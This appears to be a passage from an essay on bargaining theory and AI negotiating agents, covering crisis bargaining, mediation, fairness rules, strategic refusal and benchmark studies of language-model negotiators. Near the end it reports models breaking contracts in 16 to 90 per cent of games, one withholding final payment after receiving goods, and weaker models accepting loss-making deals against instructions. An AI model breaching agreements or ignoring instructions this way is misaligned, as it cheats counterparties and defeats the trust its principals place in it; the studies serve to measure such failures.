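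Suppose that cost is 15, so that a strong side expects 55 from fighting. If some arrangement always kept the peace, a weak side could claim to be strong at no risk, so it would have to receive at least as much on average as a strong one. Since a strong side won't accept less than 55, each side would need at least 55 on average, whatever its strength, and the prize would have to be at least 110. No arrangement can therefore rule out war, although in each possible pairing there is a division that both sides would prefer to fighting if they knew which pairing they were in.

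If the cost of war is 25, a strong side expects only 45 from fighting and will accept an equal division, so peace is certain. But the division has to ignore who is stronger, because a strong side that knew its opponent was weak would expect 65 from attacking and would no longer accept 50. A weak side expects only 5 from war but gets 50 because its opponent doesn't know it is weak.

Fey and Ramsay conclude that when the sides are uncertain about strength and the costs of war are low enough, every form of crisis bargaining with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war. By "voluntary" they mean that either side can reject a settlement at any stage, even after learning something from the talks, as states can when no court can bind them. They also find that money from an outsider can help. In the example with a cost of 15, an outsider who added 10 to the prize could give each side 55, preventing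 a war that would have destroyed 30.

### A mediator who is prepared to quit

When peace can't be guaranteed, even the best arrangement leads to some wars. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) works out how a mediator can make war as unlikely as possible. In its model, war destroys a fixed proportion of the prize instead of costing each side a fixed amount, so the same total loss can give a different result. If war destroys 30 per cent of the prize, a strong side expects 49 from fighting, and an equal split always keeps the peace, which it did not when war cost each side a fixed 15.

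Suppose instead that war destroys a quarter of the prize. A strong side then expects 67.5 against a weak opponent and 37.5 against a strong one, an average of 52.5, which is more than half the prize. With these numbers, the formulas give a plan in which the mediator meets each side alone and asks how strong it is.

- If both say they are weak, the mediator proposes 50/50.
- If one says it is strong, the mediator proposes 67.5 for it and 32.5 for the other about 69 per cent of the time, and 50/50 otherwise.
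- If both say they are strong, the mediator proposes 50/50 with probability 3/7 and otherwise quits, and they fight.

War breaks out in one dispute in seven, always between two strong sides, who end up with 37.5 each when both would have accepted 50. The mediator can't avoid these wars, because the risk of war deters weak sides from claiming to be strong. A weak side that makes this false claim averages about 62 against another weak side. Against a strong side, it ends up more than half the time in a war that is worth only 7.5 to it. Overall it expects 44, the same as it gets by telling the truth. If the mediator always found a settlement for two strong sides, the false claim would be worth 56 and every weak side would make it.

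Secrecy also helps prevent war, because a strong side offered a 50/50 split can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak, and on balance it does no better by fighting. If the two sides declared their strength directly to each other, a strong side would refuse 50/50 from an opponent it knew to be weak. At best, open talks with honest declarations end in war in about one dispute in five.

In this model, a mediator who can only propose settlements prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose them. This result assumes that the mediator is unbiased, has no private information and has no money to offer, and that each side has only two possible strengths. Most importantly, the mediator must be able to commit to quitting. According to Hörner and colleagues, a mediator who would always try again for a settlement may do no better than unmediated talks.

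### Language models compared with a Bayesian equilibrium

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how close AI agents come to what theory recommends when one of them has private information. A buyer and a seller bargain over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make and retails for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40), and the seller thinks both equally likely. They take turns sending offers and messages for up to ten rounds. Later deals are worth less to both of them, and if they don't agree, both get nothing.

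Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine language models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side acts in its own best interest at every step and sensibly updates its beliefs based on the other's offers. The prompts gave the agents the payoff formulas and the probabilities, but not the equilibrium strategy.

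| | Agreement rate | Rounds to agreement | Share of possible surplus | Share after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Strongest models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

Private information reduces the surplus even in equilibrium. When the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it and a low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer in the second round. The delay makes the rejection believable, much as the risk of a blocked sale keeps reports honest in Myerson's example. This delay loses less than 4 per cent of the surplus on average. The models lost about a third, mostly because they took more than twice as long as the equilibrium requires.

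In 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the weakest models signed a contract that lost money for one party, despite instructions to reject such offers. This happened in 0.6 per cent of negotiations among the middle group and never among the strongest.

The loss from delay is less certain than the table suggests. Each round of messages between two models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu set the discount on later deals themselves, as a stress test of delay. The total shortfall ranged from 25 to 39 per cent, depending on how patient they made the two sides. There was always a deal worth making, so every breakdown counts as an error. The results therefore don't show whether the same agents would walk away when they should, or accept a 28 per cent agreement rate where that is the best they can do.

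### Agents that could prove their private facts

All of these results assume that a party can claim anything about its private facts but prove none of it. AI agents might escape this limit, because an agent could let the other side inspect its principal's accounts or the instructions it was given. If strength can be proved, a strong side will want to prove it, and a side that offers no proof will reveal that it is weak. Both sides would then know whether each was strong or weak, and in the example with a cost of 15 they could always find a division that both prefer to war. In the sale, the parties could make every worthwhile trade and collect the full gain of 1/6.

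This objection is good where proof is easy and safe, as it may be for an invoice or a bank balance, but much weaker elsewhere. With a cost of 25, peace is already guaranteed under secrecy, and a weak side that revealed itself would have to give up at least 65 of the 100 instead of 50, or be attacked. Some facts also lose their value when shown, such as the position of hidden forces or a flaw in the other side's defences. A seller who proves a cost of 0.3 invites an offer of 0.31 unless the buyer and seller have already agreed how to split the gain. Many private facts can't be proved at all. A seller can produce an offer from another buyer but can't easily show that there isn't a better one, and a buyer's willingness to pay may not be written down anywhere.

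Developers might instead train agents to tell the truth even when lying would get them a better deal. We know little about how truthful agents are, and this seems to differ between models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one, though its bids were close to its true value. The test was small, and it didn't cover cases where an agent loses money by being honest. In Myerson's sale at the half-way price, for example, an honest buyer with a value of 100 pays 90 to a seller who falsely claims a value of 80, but would have paid 50 if the seller had been honest too.

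## Lopsided deals, rival standards of fairness and the case for refusing

Suppose that the two companies in the patent dispute know everything about each other and that a court will enforce whatever they sign. Private information and broken promises can no longer prevent a deal, but the companies still have to choose one. A prefers the lopsided deal, which is worth 10 to A and 3 to B. B prefers the full licence, which is worth 6 to each. Both deals are efficient, and both give each company more than the 2 it gets by walking away. But if each company refuses to sign anything except its favourite, there is no deal and each gets 2.

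B could always avoid this by signing the lopsided deal, since 3 is more than 2. Anyone who thinks B should sometimes refuse has to explain what B's fair share is and what B gains by turning down a deal that would have left it better off.

### Three rules for dividing the gains

Suppose the companies can draw lots between outcomes as well as choose one outright. An even chance of the full licence or the lopsided deal is then worth 8 to A and 4.5 to B on average. As the chance of the lopsided deal rises, B loses 3 for every 4 that A gains. So if A gains *a* over its outside option of 2, where *a* is between 4 and 8, B gains 7 − 0.75*a* over its own.

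The rule of equal gains chooses the efficient deal that gives both parties the same gain. Here that is the full licence, where each company gains 4.

In 1950 John Nash proposed multiplying the two parties' gains and choosing the deal with the largest product. A deal that leaves either party with almost no gain has a small product, so the rule tends to rule out extreme splits, but it doesn't require equal ones. The full licence scores 4 × 4 = 16 and the lopsided deal scores 8 × 1 = 8. The highest score lies between them, where *a*(7 − 0.75*a*) is largest, with *a* as A's gain. A then gains 4.67 and B gains 3.5, for a product of 16.33. The companies can reach this point by choosing between the two deals by lottery, with a one-in-six chance of the lopsided one, which gives them average payoffs of 6.67 and 5.5.

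Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky suggested another rule in 1975, which gives both parties the same share of the most each could gain without pushing the other below its outside option. B can gain at most 4, from the full licence. A can gain up to 8.5, from an even chance of the lopsided deal or the deal that leaves B with 1, because B then gets 2 on average, which equals its outside option. A's gain should therefore be 8.5/4 = 2.125 times B's. A gains 5.73 and B gains 2.70, about 67 per cent of the maximum for each, so their payoffs are 7.73 and 4.70.

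*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) lists these three rules together with a utilitarian one, which chooses the largest total. The utilitarian rule picks the lopsided deal here. It ignores outside options, so in other cases it could choose a deal that one party would do better to refuse.

| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total | Chance of the lopsided deal |
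|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0% |
| Nash | 6.67 | 5.5 | 12.17 | 17% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.73 | 4.70 | 12.43 | 43% |
| Utilitarian | 10 | 3 | 13 | 100% |

All four results are peaceful and efficient, and both companies prefer every one of them to leaving.

Each of the first three rules has an awkward consequence, which helps to explain why none has become the accepted standard. The equal gains rule needs a common unit for comparing the two companies' benefits. Suppose again that B is close to insolvency and each million matters ten times as much to B as to A. To equalise the benefits, the rule must give A ten times as many millions as B, so the deal moves to about 10.10 for A and 2.81 for B. The company that needs the money more gets less of it, because a small sum does it as much good as a large sum does A. The other two rules give the same result as before, because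 the change multiplies every product of gains by ten and leaves B's share of its best possible gain the same.

Nash's rule can penalise a party whose prospects improve. Suppose a tax break raises B's payoff from the lopsided deal from 3 to 4 and changes nothing else. Moving towards that deal now costs B only 2 for every 4 that A gains, so the rule shifts further in A's favour, to 8 for A and 5 for B, which leaves B half a million worse off than without the tax break. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's payoff would have risen from 4.70 to 4.88.

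The outcome under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on deals that nobody would sign. If the deal that leaves B with 1 became impossible, A's best possible gain would fall from 8.5 to 8, and the rule would then give A 7.6 and B 4.8. That is 0.1 more for B, who would never have signed the lost deal. Removing such a deal would not change the outcome under Nash's rule, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

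### How two fair-minded agents can fail to agree

Suppose A's agent follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B's agent follows equal gains. A's agent asks for 7.73 and B's agent asks for 6, but giving A 7.73 leaves only 4.70 for B. If both hold firm, each company gets 2, which is 4 less than A would have received under B's proposal and 2.70 less than B would have received under A's. Each agent applied a rule that it would also have followed if the companies had swapped places. Neither was bluffing or trying to get as much as it could, since A's agent could have asked for 10.

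Self-interest can still affect which rule each company adopts. A's payoff rises from the top of the table to the bottom while B's falls, so A's managers will probably find the arguments for the lower rows more persuasive. B would have difficulty showing that A's managers chose their rule out of self-interest, and the managers may not know it themselves.

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), lists incompatible commitments as a cause of conflict between very capable AI systems, separate from private information and unenforceable promises. Better ways of proving facts or guaranteeing promises don't remove this cause, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Clifton adds that a greater ability to make commitments could increase the danger.

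DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how such a clash could arise. Two AI agents can each commit in advance, for example to never accepting less than half of some resource, and can choose what to find out about each other first. An agent that commits early may get its way if the other can still adapt. Each therefore has some reason to avoid learning what the other has done, so that the other can't influence it. If one commits to demanding 50 per cent and the other 70 per cent, both fall back on their outside options, which might include fighting. The paper is a conceptual sketch with no measurements, and it leaves out reputation and private information.

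### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues seem to have been the first to study the problem in agents that learn by trial and error. They imagined companies that train their negotiating systems separately and deploy them without agreeing on a rule. They used the term "normative disagreement" for cases where the systems' training favours different welfare functions. A welfare function is a formula, like each of the four rules in the table, that scores an outcome for the parties together.

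The problem is worst in asymmetric games. If B had as good a factory as A, there would also be a deal worth 3 to A and 10 to B. A coin toss between the two lopsided deals would be worth 6.5 to each company on average, and all four rules would accept it. The actual dispute has no mirror-image deal, so no compromise stands out in this way.

Even in an asymmetrical game, some efficient outcomes are hard to defend on any principle. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game whose two efficient outcomes pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). No impartial rule would choose the second, because swapping the players' payoffs gives (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10). Impartiality can therefore rule out the least reasonable demands, but it may leave several reasonable ones.

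Their experiments used four simple games, two of which had one obvious form of cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Coin Game, two players on a grid get 1 point for each coin they pick up and lose 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour, so they do best if each collects only coins of its own colour.

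The other two were bargaining games. In one, the players prefer different concerts, Bach or Stravinsky, but get something only if they choose the same one. With payoffs of, say, (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, Bach has the larger total, Stravinsky gives equal payoffs, and a coin toss between them has the largest product of expected payoffs. In the other, an altered Coin Game, the players get the largest total by always collecting certain coins together, but this favours one of them. The disadvantaged player can even out the payoffs by sometimes taking a coin alone.

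Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods. In the first, LOLA, each agent accounts for how its actions will affect the other's learning, and nobody specifies a welfare function. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, the experimenter chooses a welfare function, and the agent learns one policy that serves it and another that punishes a partner who departs from it. After training, the researchers paired each agent with its training partner and then with agents that had trained separately.

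In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, agents usually cooperated with strangers too. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with strangers that had the same welfare function and much worse with strangers that had a different one. LOLA agents settled on different efficient outcomes in different training runs, so two agents that each cooperated well with a familiar partner could fail with each other, although nobody had taught them conflicting norms. An outcome counted as a full success if it was the best by any of the welfare functions in use, so the poor scores reflect value that the agents lost.

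Some agents also mistook disagreement for cheating. In the altered Coin Game, a tit-for-tat agent sometimes classified the other player's moves as defection and punished them, even though those moves served an impartial welfare function.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a set of welfare functions instead of one. If the other player seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again from its own set, and it punishes only after checking for this kind of disagreement. In the concert game, agents whose sets overlapped came close to the Pareto frontier. Agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had nothing in common.

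Others can exploit this flexibility. Suppose A's agent will accept either the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or equal gains, and B's agent will accept only equal gains. They end up with the full licence, and A gets 1.73 less than it would under Kalai–Smorodinsky. A still does much better than if talks broke down, but B's principal has benefited from having a stubborn agent. If A's principal notices and removes equal gains from its agent's set, both companies are back at 2. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between flexibility and exploitability as fundamental. They also point out that their agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real negotiators seldom do, and that people had written the list of welfare functions by hand.

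More recent tests have used language models. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) found that pairs of driving agents with fairness-oriented objectives generally agreed more often than pairs in which both were aggressive. Conflict escalated in every trial that broke down but in only 2.7 per cent of those that ended in agreement. Some negotiations recovered from confrontation when one side lowered its demand, even while it kept arguing. These results fit the idea that shared norms make agreement easier. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement about fairness, because an aggressive agent isn't the same as a fair-minded agent with a different rule.

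### Refusing an unfair deal on purpose

An agent that accepts any rule of fairness invites exploitation, but if it accepts only its own, negotiations will often break down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory and dangers of advanced AI, proposed something in between in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

Suppose Ann and Ben play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each can read the other's strategy in full before play begins, so they can reach an agreement without a court. Cooperating throughout gives them (12, 12), with Ann's payoff first, and defecting throughout gives them (8, 8).

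Ben's strategy is to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that Ann cooperates in all four. This would give (9, 14), which is efficient and gives Ann 1 more than if they both defected throughout. Yudkowsky thinks Ann should obviously refuse. If she is willing to accept (9, 14), anyone who can read her strategy will offer her that instead of (12, 12). Ann would be exploitable, meaning that the other side gains by offering her less than her fair share because she accepts it.

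Refusing everything except (12, 12) has a different drawback. Suppose Ben honestly believes that (11, 13) is the fair result. (Lotteries between the outcomes above could give Ben only 12.67 when Ann gets 11, but the exact figure doesn't affect the argument.) If both insist on their own idea of fairness, they end up with (8, 8).

Yudkowsky suggests that Ann accept an unfair deal if Ben also does worse under it than under the deal she considers fair. If Ann accepted (11, 13), Ben would get 13 instead of 12 by claiming that fairness favours him, and other players would learn to make similar claims. If she accepts (10, 11), Ben gets 11 instead of 12, so his claim leaves him worse off. Ben can also accept (10, 11), because Ann gets less than the 11 he thought fair for her. Both do better than if they had defected throughout.

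The deal (10, 11) is inefficient, because (12, 12) is better for both players. Ann and Ben accept the waste so that neither of them profits from a skewed idea of fairness. The patent companies could do something similar. If B thinks the full licence is fair, it can sign the wasteful equal deal, which gives each company 4, without rewarding A for holding out. Signing the lopsided deal would give A 4 more than B thinks fair.

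Ann could list deals that start with the one she considers fair and get worse for both players, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). If Ben does the same from his own starting point, they should be able to meet in the middle. Yudkowsky adds that Ann might end her list well before the no-cooperation outcome if the deals become too skewed. She also has to consider Ben's other options. An unfair buyer who is offered half the usual quantity at a lower price, for example, loses nothing if a shop next door makes the same offer.

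Yudkowsky applies the same test when bargaining fails. A player should end up worse off than without cooperation only if the opponent does too. This rules out giving in to blackmail, which is the extreme case of a lopsided peace.

### Accepting some of the time

Often there is no suitable list of worse deals, and Ann can only accept or refuse. In that case, she can accept each unfair offer with a probability low enough that Ben gains nothing by making it.

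Suppose Ann and Ben both get nothing without a deal, and Ann thinks a fair deal would give them 10 each. Ben offers her 4 and would keep 15. If Ann accepts with probability 2/3, Ben can expect 2/3 × 15 = 10, the same as from the fair deal. If she accepts slightly less often, he does slightly worse by being unfair. Ann can then expect just under 2.67, which is more than the 0 she would get by always refusing but less than the 4 from always accepting. Negotiations break down in a little over a third of such cases, even though a deal would have left both better off.

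Yudkowsky's reference page *Ultimatum Game* (2016) gives a formula for dividing $10 when the fair share is $5. The recipient accepts an offer of *q* dollars, where *q* is less than 5, with probability 5/(10 − *q*) raised to the power 1.01. Because of the exponent, the proposer averages slightly less from a low offer than the $5 a fair offer would bring. A proposer who offers $4 succeeds about 83 per cent of the time and gets just under $5 on average, while the recipient gets about $3.30.

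When the outside options aren't zero, the right probability of accepting depends on them. If A offers B the lopsided deal in the patent dispute, A gets 10 if B accepts and 2 if B refuses. B has to accept less than half the time to keep A's average below 6. B would then average about 2.5, compared with 3 from always accepting, and more than half of these negotiations would break down. Fewer break down when the two sides disagree less about what is fair. If A asks for its Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff of 7.73, B can accept almost 70 per cent of the time.

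A party that refuses at random is like the mediator who sometimes has to let two strong sides fight. In both cases a settlement would be better for everyone at the moment of refusal, and the refusal deters others only if they expect it. According to Yudkowsky, the scheme was a response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, that no bargaining solution can be on the Pareto frontier and also give the parties no incentive to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky gives up some efficiency to get honest claims.

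### Garrabrant's fair sets

Yudkowsky's post gives an informal principle and a few numbers. Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, turned the principle into a general procedure and proved that the procedure always produces an answer.

Each player has a "fair set", the set of all outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. It can include outcomes in which the player exploits somebody else. From the outcomes in every player's fair set, the procedure chooses one that is Pareto-efficient among them. That outcome may not be Pareto-efficient in the game as a whole.

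Garrabrant ensures that the fair sets have at least one outcome in common by restricting what may count as a fair set. Whatever the other players do, a player must have some response after which it doesn't feel exploited, and these responses must change without sudden jumps as the others' actions change. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one outcome in which every player is responding acceptably to all the others. From these outcomes, the procedure can pick those that are best for one player, then from those the best for the next, and so on. No other outcome in the shared set is better for one player than the final choice without being worse for another.

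Garrabrant's examples use a prisoner's dilemma in which players choose how often to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so each gets 1 if both always cooperate and 0 if neither ever does. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, the fair sets overlap wherever both cooperate equally often. The best of these outcomes is full cooperation.

In the second example, each player thinks that it should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each lets the other get at most 0.8, less 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. In the best outcome that both accept, they get the same payoff *u*, where *u* = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*). This gives 0.9*u* = 0.69, so *u* is about 0.77. Both cooperate about 77 per cent of the time, and because of the disagreement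 each gets almost a quarter less than it would under full cooperation.

Most of that loss comes from the disagreement itself. With no penalty, each player would get 0.8. A penalty of 0.5 per unit would reduce that to 0.5, and a penalty of about 0.73 would end cooperation entirely. When both sides respond harshly to unfairness, they can therefore lose all the gains from cooperation, even though each claimed the right to defect only a tenth of the time.

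In the third example, Ann objects only to getting less than Ben, while Ben always cooperates and considers that fair. Every outcome in which Ben always cooperates is efficient and acceptable to both. These outcomes include full cooperation, worth 1 to each, and one in which Ann never cooperates and gets 2 while Ben gets −1. The procedure chooses among them all arbitrarily, so it protects players from exploitation only to the extent that they object to it.

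### Is refusing worth the cost?

In any single encounter, refusing an offer makes the refuser poorer. Someone who turns down $1 out of $10 gets nothing, and under standard theory a rational person accepts if the game is played only once. Refusing is worthwhile only if it changes the offers people make. That can happen if the other side predicts the refusal, as when Ben reads Ann's strategy, or if other people hear about it. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes an evolutionary model from 2000 in which fairness can evolve when those making offers know which deals the other party has accepted before. Strangers have much less reason to refuse if they will never meet again, their past dealings are secret and they can't read each other's intentions.

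People often refuse lopsided deals even when refusing leaves them with nothing. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky cites a study in which people accepted $5 out of $10 in 96 per cent of cases, $4 in 79 per cent, $3 in 45 per cent and $1 in 20 per cent. A proposer facing these people would earn most by offering $5, which yields $4.80 on average, compared with $3.15 for offering $3. People are far more willing to accept $2 if they know that the proposer couldn't have offered more, which suggests that they respond to the proposer's choice as well as to the unequal result. Norms also vary. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of an economics textbook, compares American students with Kenyan farmers and reports that almost half of the farmers rejected an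 offer of 30 per cent. These experiments show that refusal is common and can make fair offers profitable, but not that the people who refused were better off for it.

Refusing lopsided offers also works less well when many others accept them. Yudkowsky gives an example in which most people accept an offer of $3 out of $10 with probability 0.7, so the proposer expects $4.90, slightly less than the $5 from a fair split. If more than one person in fourteen accepts with probability 0.9, the proposer's average rises above $5, and making the low offer to everybody becomes profitable. Those who resist then have to refuse more often, at a greater cost to themselves. This could matter for AI agents, since *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers in its bargaining game.

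DiGiovanni raised a more basic objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). A policy of fair demands and measured refusals works if the other side sees the policy and chooses its best response. But the person who adopts it deliberately doesn't adjust to the other side's demands, for fear of exploitation, and the other side may reason the same way. Ben may have locked in an unfair demand before he learned anything about Ann, because he expected most people to give in. Ann's refusals then punish Ben without having influenced him, and they cost her money too. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, but nobody can count on every capable agent adopting the same policy. The objection defeats the claim that refusal solves bargaining in general. It matters less in ordinary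 commerce, where a negotiating agent meets many customers and suppliers who can test its responses and adjust their offers.

The argument for refusal also takes the fair point for granted. Yudkowsky's 2013 post openly assumes a "magical" definition of fairness, because anyone can rescale the payoffs, which leaves no canonical even split. One commenter proposed Nash's product, but the method works equally well with any of the four rules in the table, and it protects an outrageous standard as well as a modest one. If A sincerely believed that the lopsided deal was fair, A would see the full licence as exploitation by B and would have to accept it less than a quarter of the time to keep B's average below 3.

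In the comments on the same post, Armstrong argued that the penalty can be zero if each player gets what the other thinks is fair for them. Ann gets the 11 that Ben thinks she deserves, and Ben gets the 12 that Ann thinks he deserves. Both do better than at (10, 11), and neither gains by exaggerating, because Ann's idea of fairness determines only Ben's payoff and Ben's determines only Ann's. In the patent dispute, where A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B follows equal gains, A would get 6 and B would get 4.70. With random refusals, A would get slightly less than 6 and B about 3.88.

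Another commenter objected that a penalty of zero leaves Ben with no reason to care what happens to Ann. If he is even slightly spiteful, he can declare that she deserves less without losing anything. Armstrong had already accepted that blackmail is possible once the players negotiate over improvements to the result. A very small penalty deters the spiteful player and leaves both players only slightly worse off. In Garrabrant's second example, raising the penalty from zero to 0.1 leaves each player worse off by only about 0.03.

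Any scheme that makes a failure to agree less harmful may also tempt people to demand more. DiGiovanni imagines a hostile AI system that declines to join Yudkowsky's step-by-step procedure because it expects the other side to bargain harder once both know they will avoid the worst outcome. The other side could commit not to bargain harder, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved without the procedure, which is hard to verify.

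Safe Pareto improvements are meant to make a breakdown in bargaining less harmful without changing who gets what. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes a version in which two agents can read each other's programs. The agents first work out what their original demands would lead to. If their programs agree on the same outcome that is better for both, they switch to it. Otherwise they act as they would have done anyway.

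## What tests of AI negotiators show about agreement, joint value and the split

The arguments for refusing unfair deals assume that both sides can see which deals are possible and disagree only about how to divide the gains. Negotiators who don't know each other's priorities may never find the best deals, even if both are fair-minded. Suppose A and B must settle two issues. A values issue 1 at 8 points and issue 2 at 2, and B values issue 1 at 2 and issue 2 at 8. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5 points. If A takes all of issue 1 and B takes all of issue 2, each gets 8. Both deals avoid conflict, give the two sides equal points and count the same toward the agreement rate, but the even split yields 10 points in total instead of 16.

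Starting from the even split, B could give A a tenth of issue 1 in return for a tenth of issue 2. Each would gain 0.8 points and lose 0.2. From any deal, both parties can keep gaining through such trades until A has all of issue 1 or B has all of issue 2, so only deals that meet one of those conditions are Pareto-efficient.

A may never propose the swap if it assumes that B shares its priorities. It would then expect the full trade to leave B with only 2 points, and the even split would look like the best fair deal. Neither side would complain about getting 5 points, so a reader of the conversation would see no sign of the loss.

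### Agreements that waste value

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a larger version of this problem. Two agents bargained over a job offer or a supply contract with five issues, each with five options. Each agent had a private scorecard and was better off walking away than accepting less than 30 per cent of its maximum score. The agents could gain by trading two of the issues against each other. They wanted opposite things on a third, cared little about a fourth, and wanted the same thing on the fifth, where they only had to notice that they agreed. Each of the 40 scenarios had 3,125 possible packages, few enough for Li and colleagues to work out the whole Pareto frontier.

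The agents agreed in 96.2 per cent of 160 negotiations, but the average deal lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint value. In 76.6 per cent of deals, they failed to settle the shared issue the way both wanted. For comparison, Li and colleagues calculated how well the agents would have done by picking at random from the packages both sides would accept.

| | Language models | Random acceptable package |
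|---|---|---|
| Deals on the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Shared issue settled as both wanted | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models lost slightly less value than random choice would have, and the differences on the other two measures could be due to chance. Lost value is more informative than the share of deals on the frontier, which counts a deal one step short of the frontier the same as a terrible one. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because the random packages are all ones that both sides would accept, while the models had to find such a package themselves. Li and colleagues don't name the two families of models they used, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to others.

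Dishonesty explains little of the loss. Agents told to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5 per cent of the joint value, and agents allowed to mislead lost 21.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in what the agents believed about each other. After each negotiation, they showed a model the transcript and asked what each party wanted. A model in one negotiator's position identified the other's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They then showed the same transcripts to a reader that had not taken part but had its own scorecard. The reader identified a party's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when its scorecard matched that party's, and 51.6 per cent of the time when the priorities on its scorecard were reversed. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the reader must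 have been projecting its own preferences onto the party, as A did in the two-issue example.

A single model did all of this reading. Misjudging the other side seems to explain only part of the lost value. Pairs with more accurate beliefs settled the shared issue correctly more often (26.7 against 18.8 per cent), but they lost almost as much value overall (20.0 against 21.3 per cent).

Another way to test the explanation is to tell the agents what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, using negotiations over a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. They used Qwen3-235B for both sides and ran 100 negotiations per condition. They scored each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). When neither side knew the other's priorities, the deals were on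 average 0.084 from the nearest efficient contract. When both had a ranked summary of what the other valued, the average distance fell to 0.053.

So information reduced the waste but didn't eliminate it. Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to state something it would concede and something it wanted in return before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

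Between 5 and 22 per cent of these negotiations ended without a deal, depending on the condition. Cosentino and colleagues set each side's walk-away value at the worst contract open to it, so almost any deal should have been better than none. The differences between conditions are less reliable, because the condition without information or trading instructions was run in both experiments, and 13 per cent of its negotiations broke down in one and 5 per cent in the other.

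### Agreements that leave a party worse off

In the tests by Li and Cosentino, an agent could read the value of a deal off its scorecard, but in real contracts it often has to work out what the terms will be worth. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a test in which a customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language. The contract covers eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, during which ingredient prices change, food spoils and some supplies never arrive. Only the caterer has private information about these risks. If the customer and caterer don't agree, each keeps the money it started with.

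Sajja and colleagues tested every pairing of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol three times in each of six environments. The agents agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 24 of those deals (15.1 per cent) left at least one party worse off than if it had walked away.

These figures are expected values that assume each side keeps to the contract as long as the other does, so the harm comes from the terms themselves and not from cheating. Most of the harm occurred in the least predictable environments. In one of these, only 3 of the 9 pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, and in another, 7 of 9 did. In the remaining four environments, all nine did.

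Better deals were available even in the hardest environments. As a baseline, Sajja and colleagues wrote a simple negotiating program that starts with a high target and gradually lowers it towards its outside option. Without revealing their private information, two copies of the program could find contracts that benefited both sides where the language models often failed. The models never added contingency clauses unprompted, such as one that carries a missed delivery over to the following week. When the prompt encouraged them to, they added such clauses, but this did little to improve the chance that the parties could keep to the contract.

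Fearon's argument for peace depends on both sides keeping their promises. In a separate test, Sajja and colleagues gave the same three models ready-made contracts to carry out with a programmed partner that complied until the model broke the terms. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, when it played the customer, and typically withheld the final payment once it had all the goods. The models kept the easiest contracts no more often than the hardest.

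These agents were told to maximise their payoffs, and nothing in the game punished a breach after the last delivery. When they were told not to break the contract first, or reminded that the parties would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The models also earned less, since much of their advantage had come from cheating.

### Bargaining with a counterpart whose limits are known

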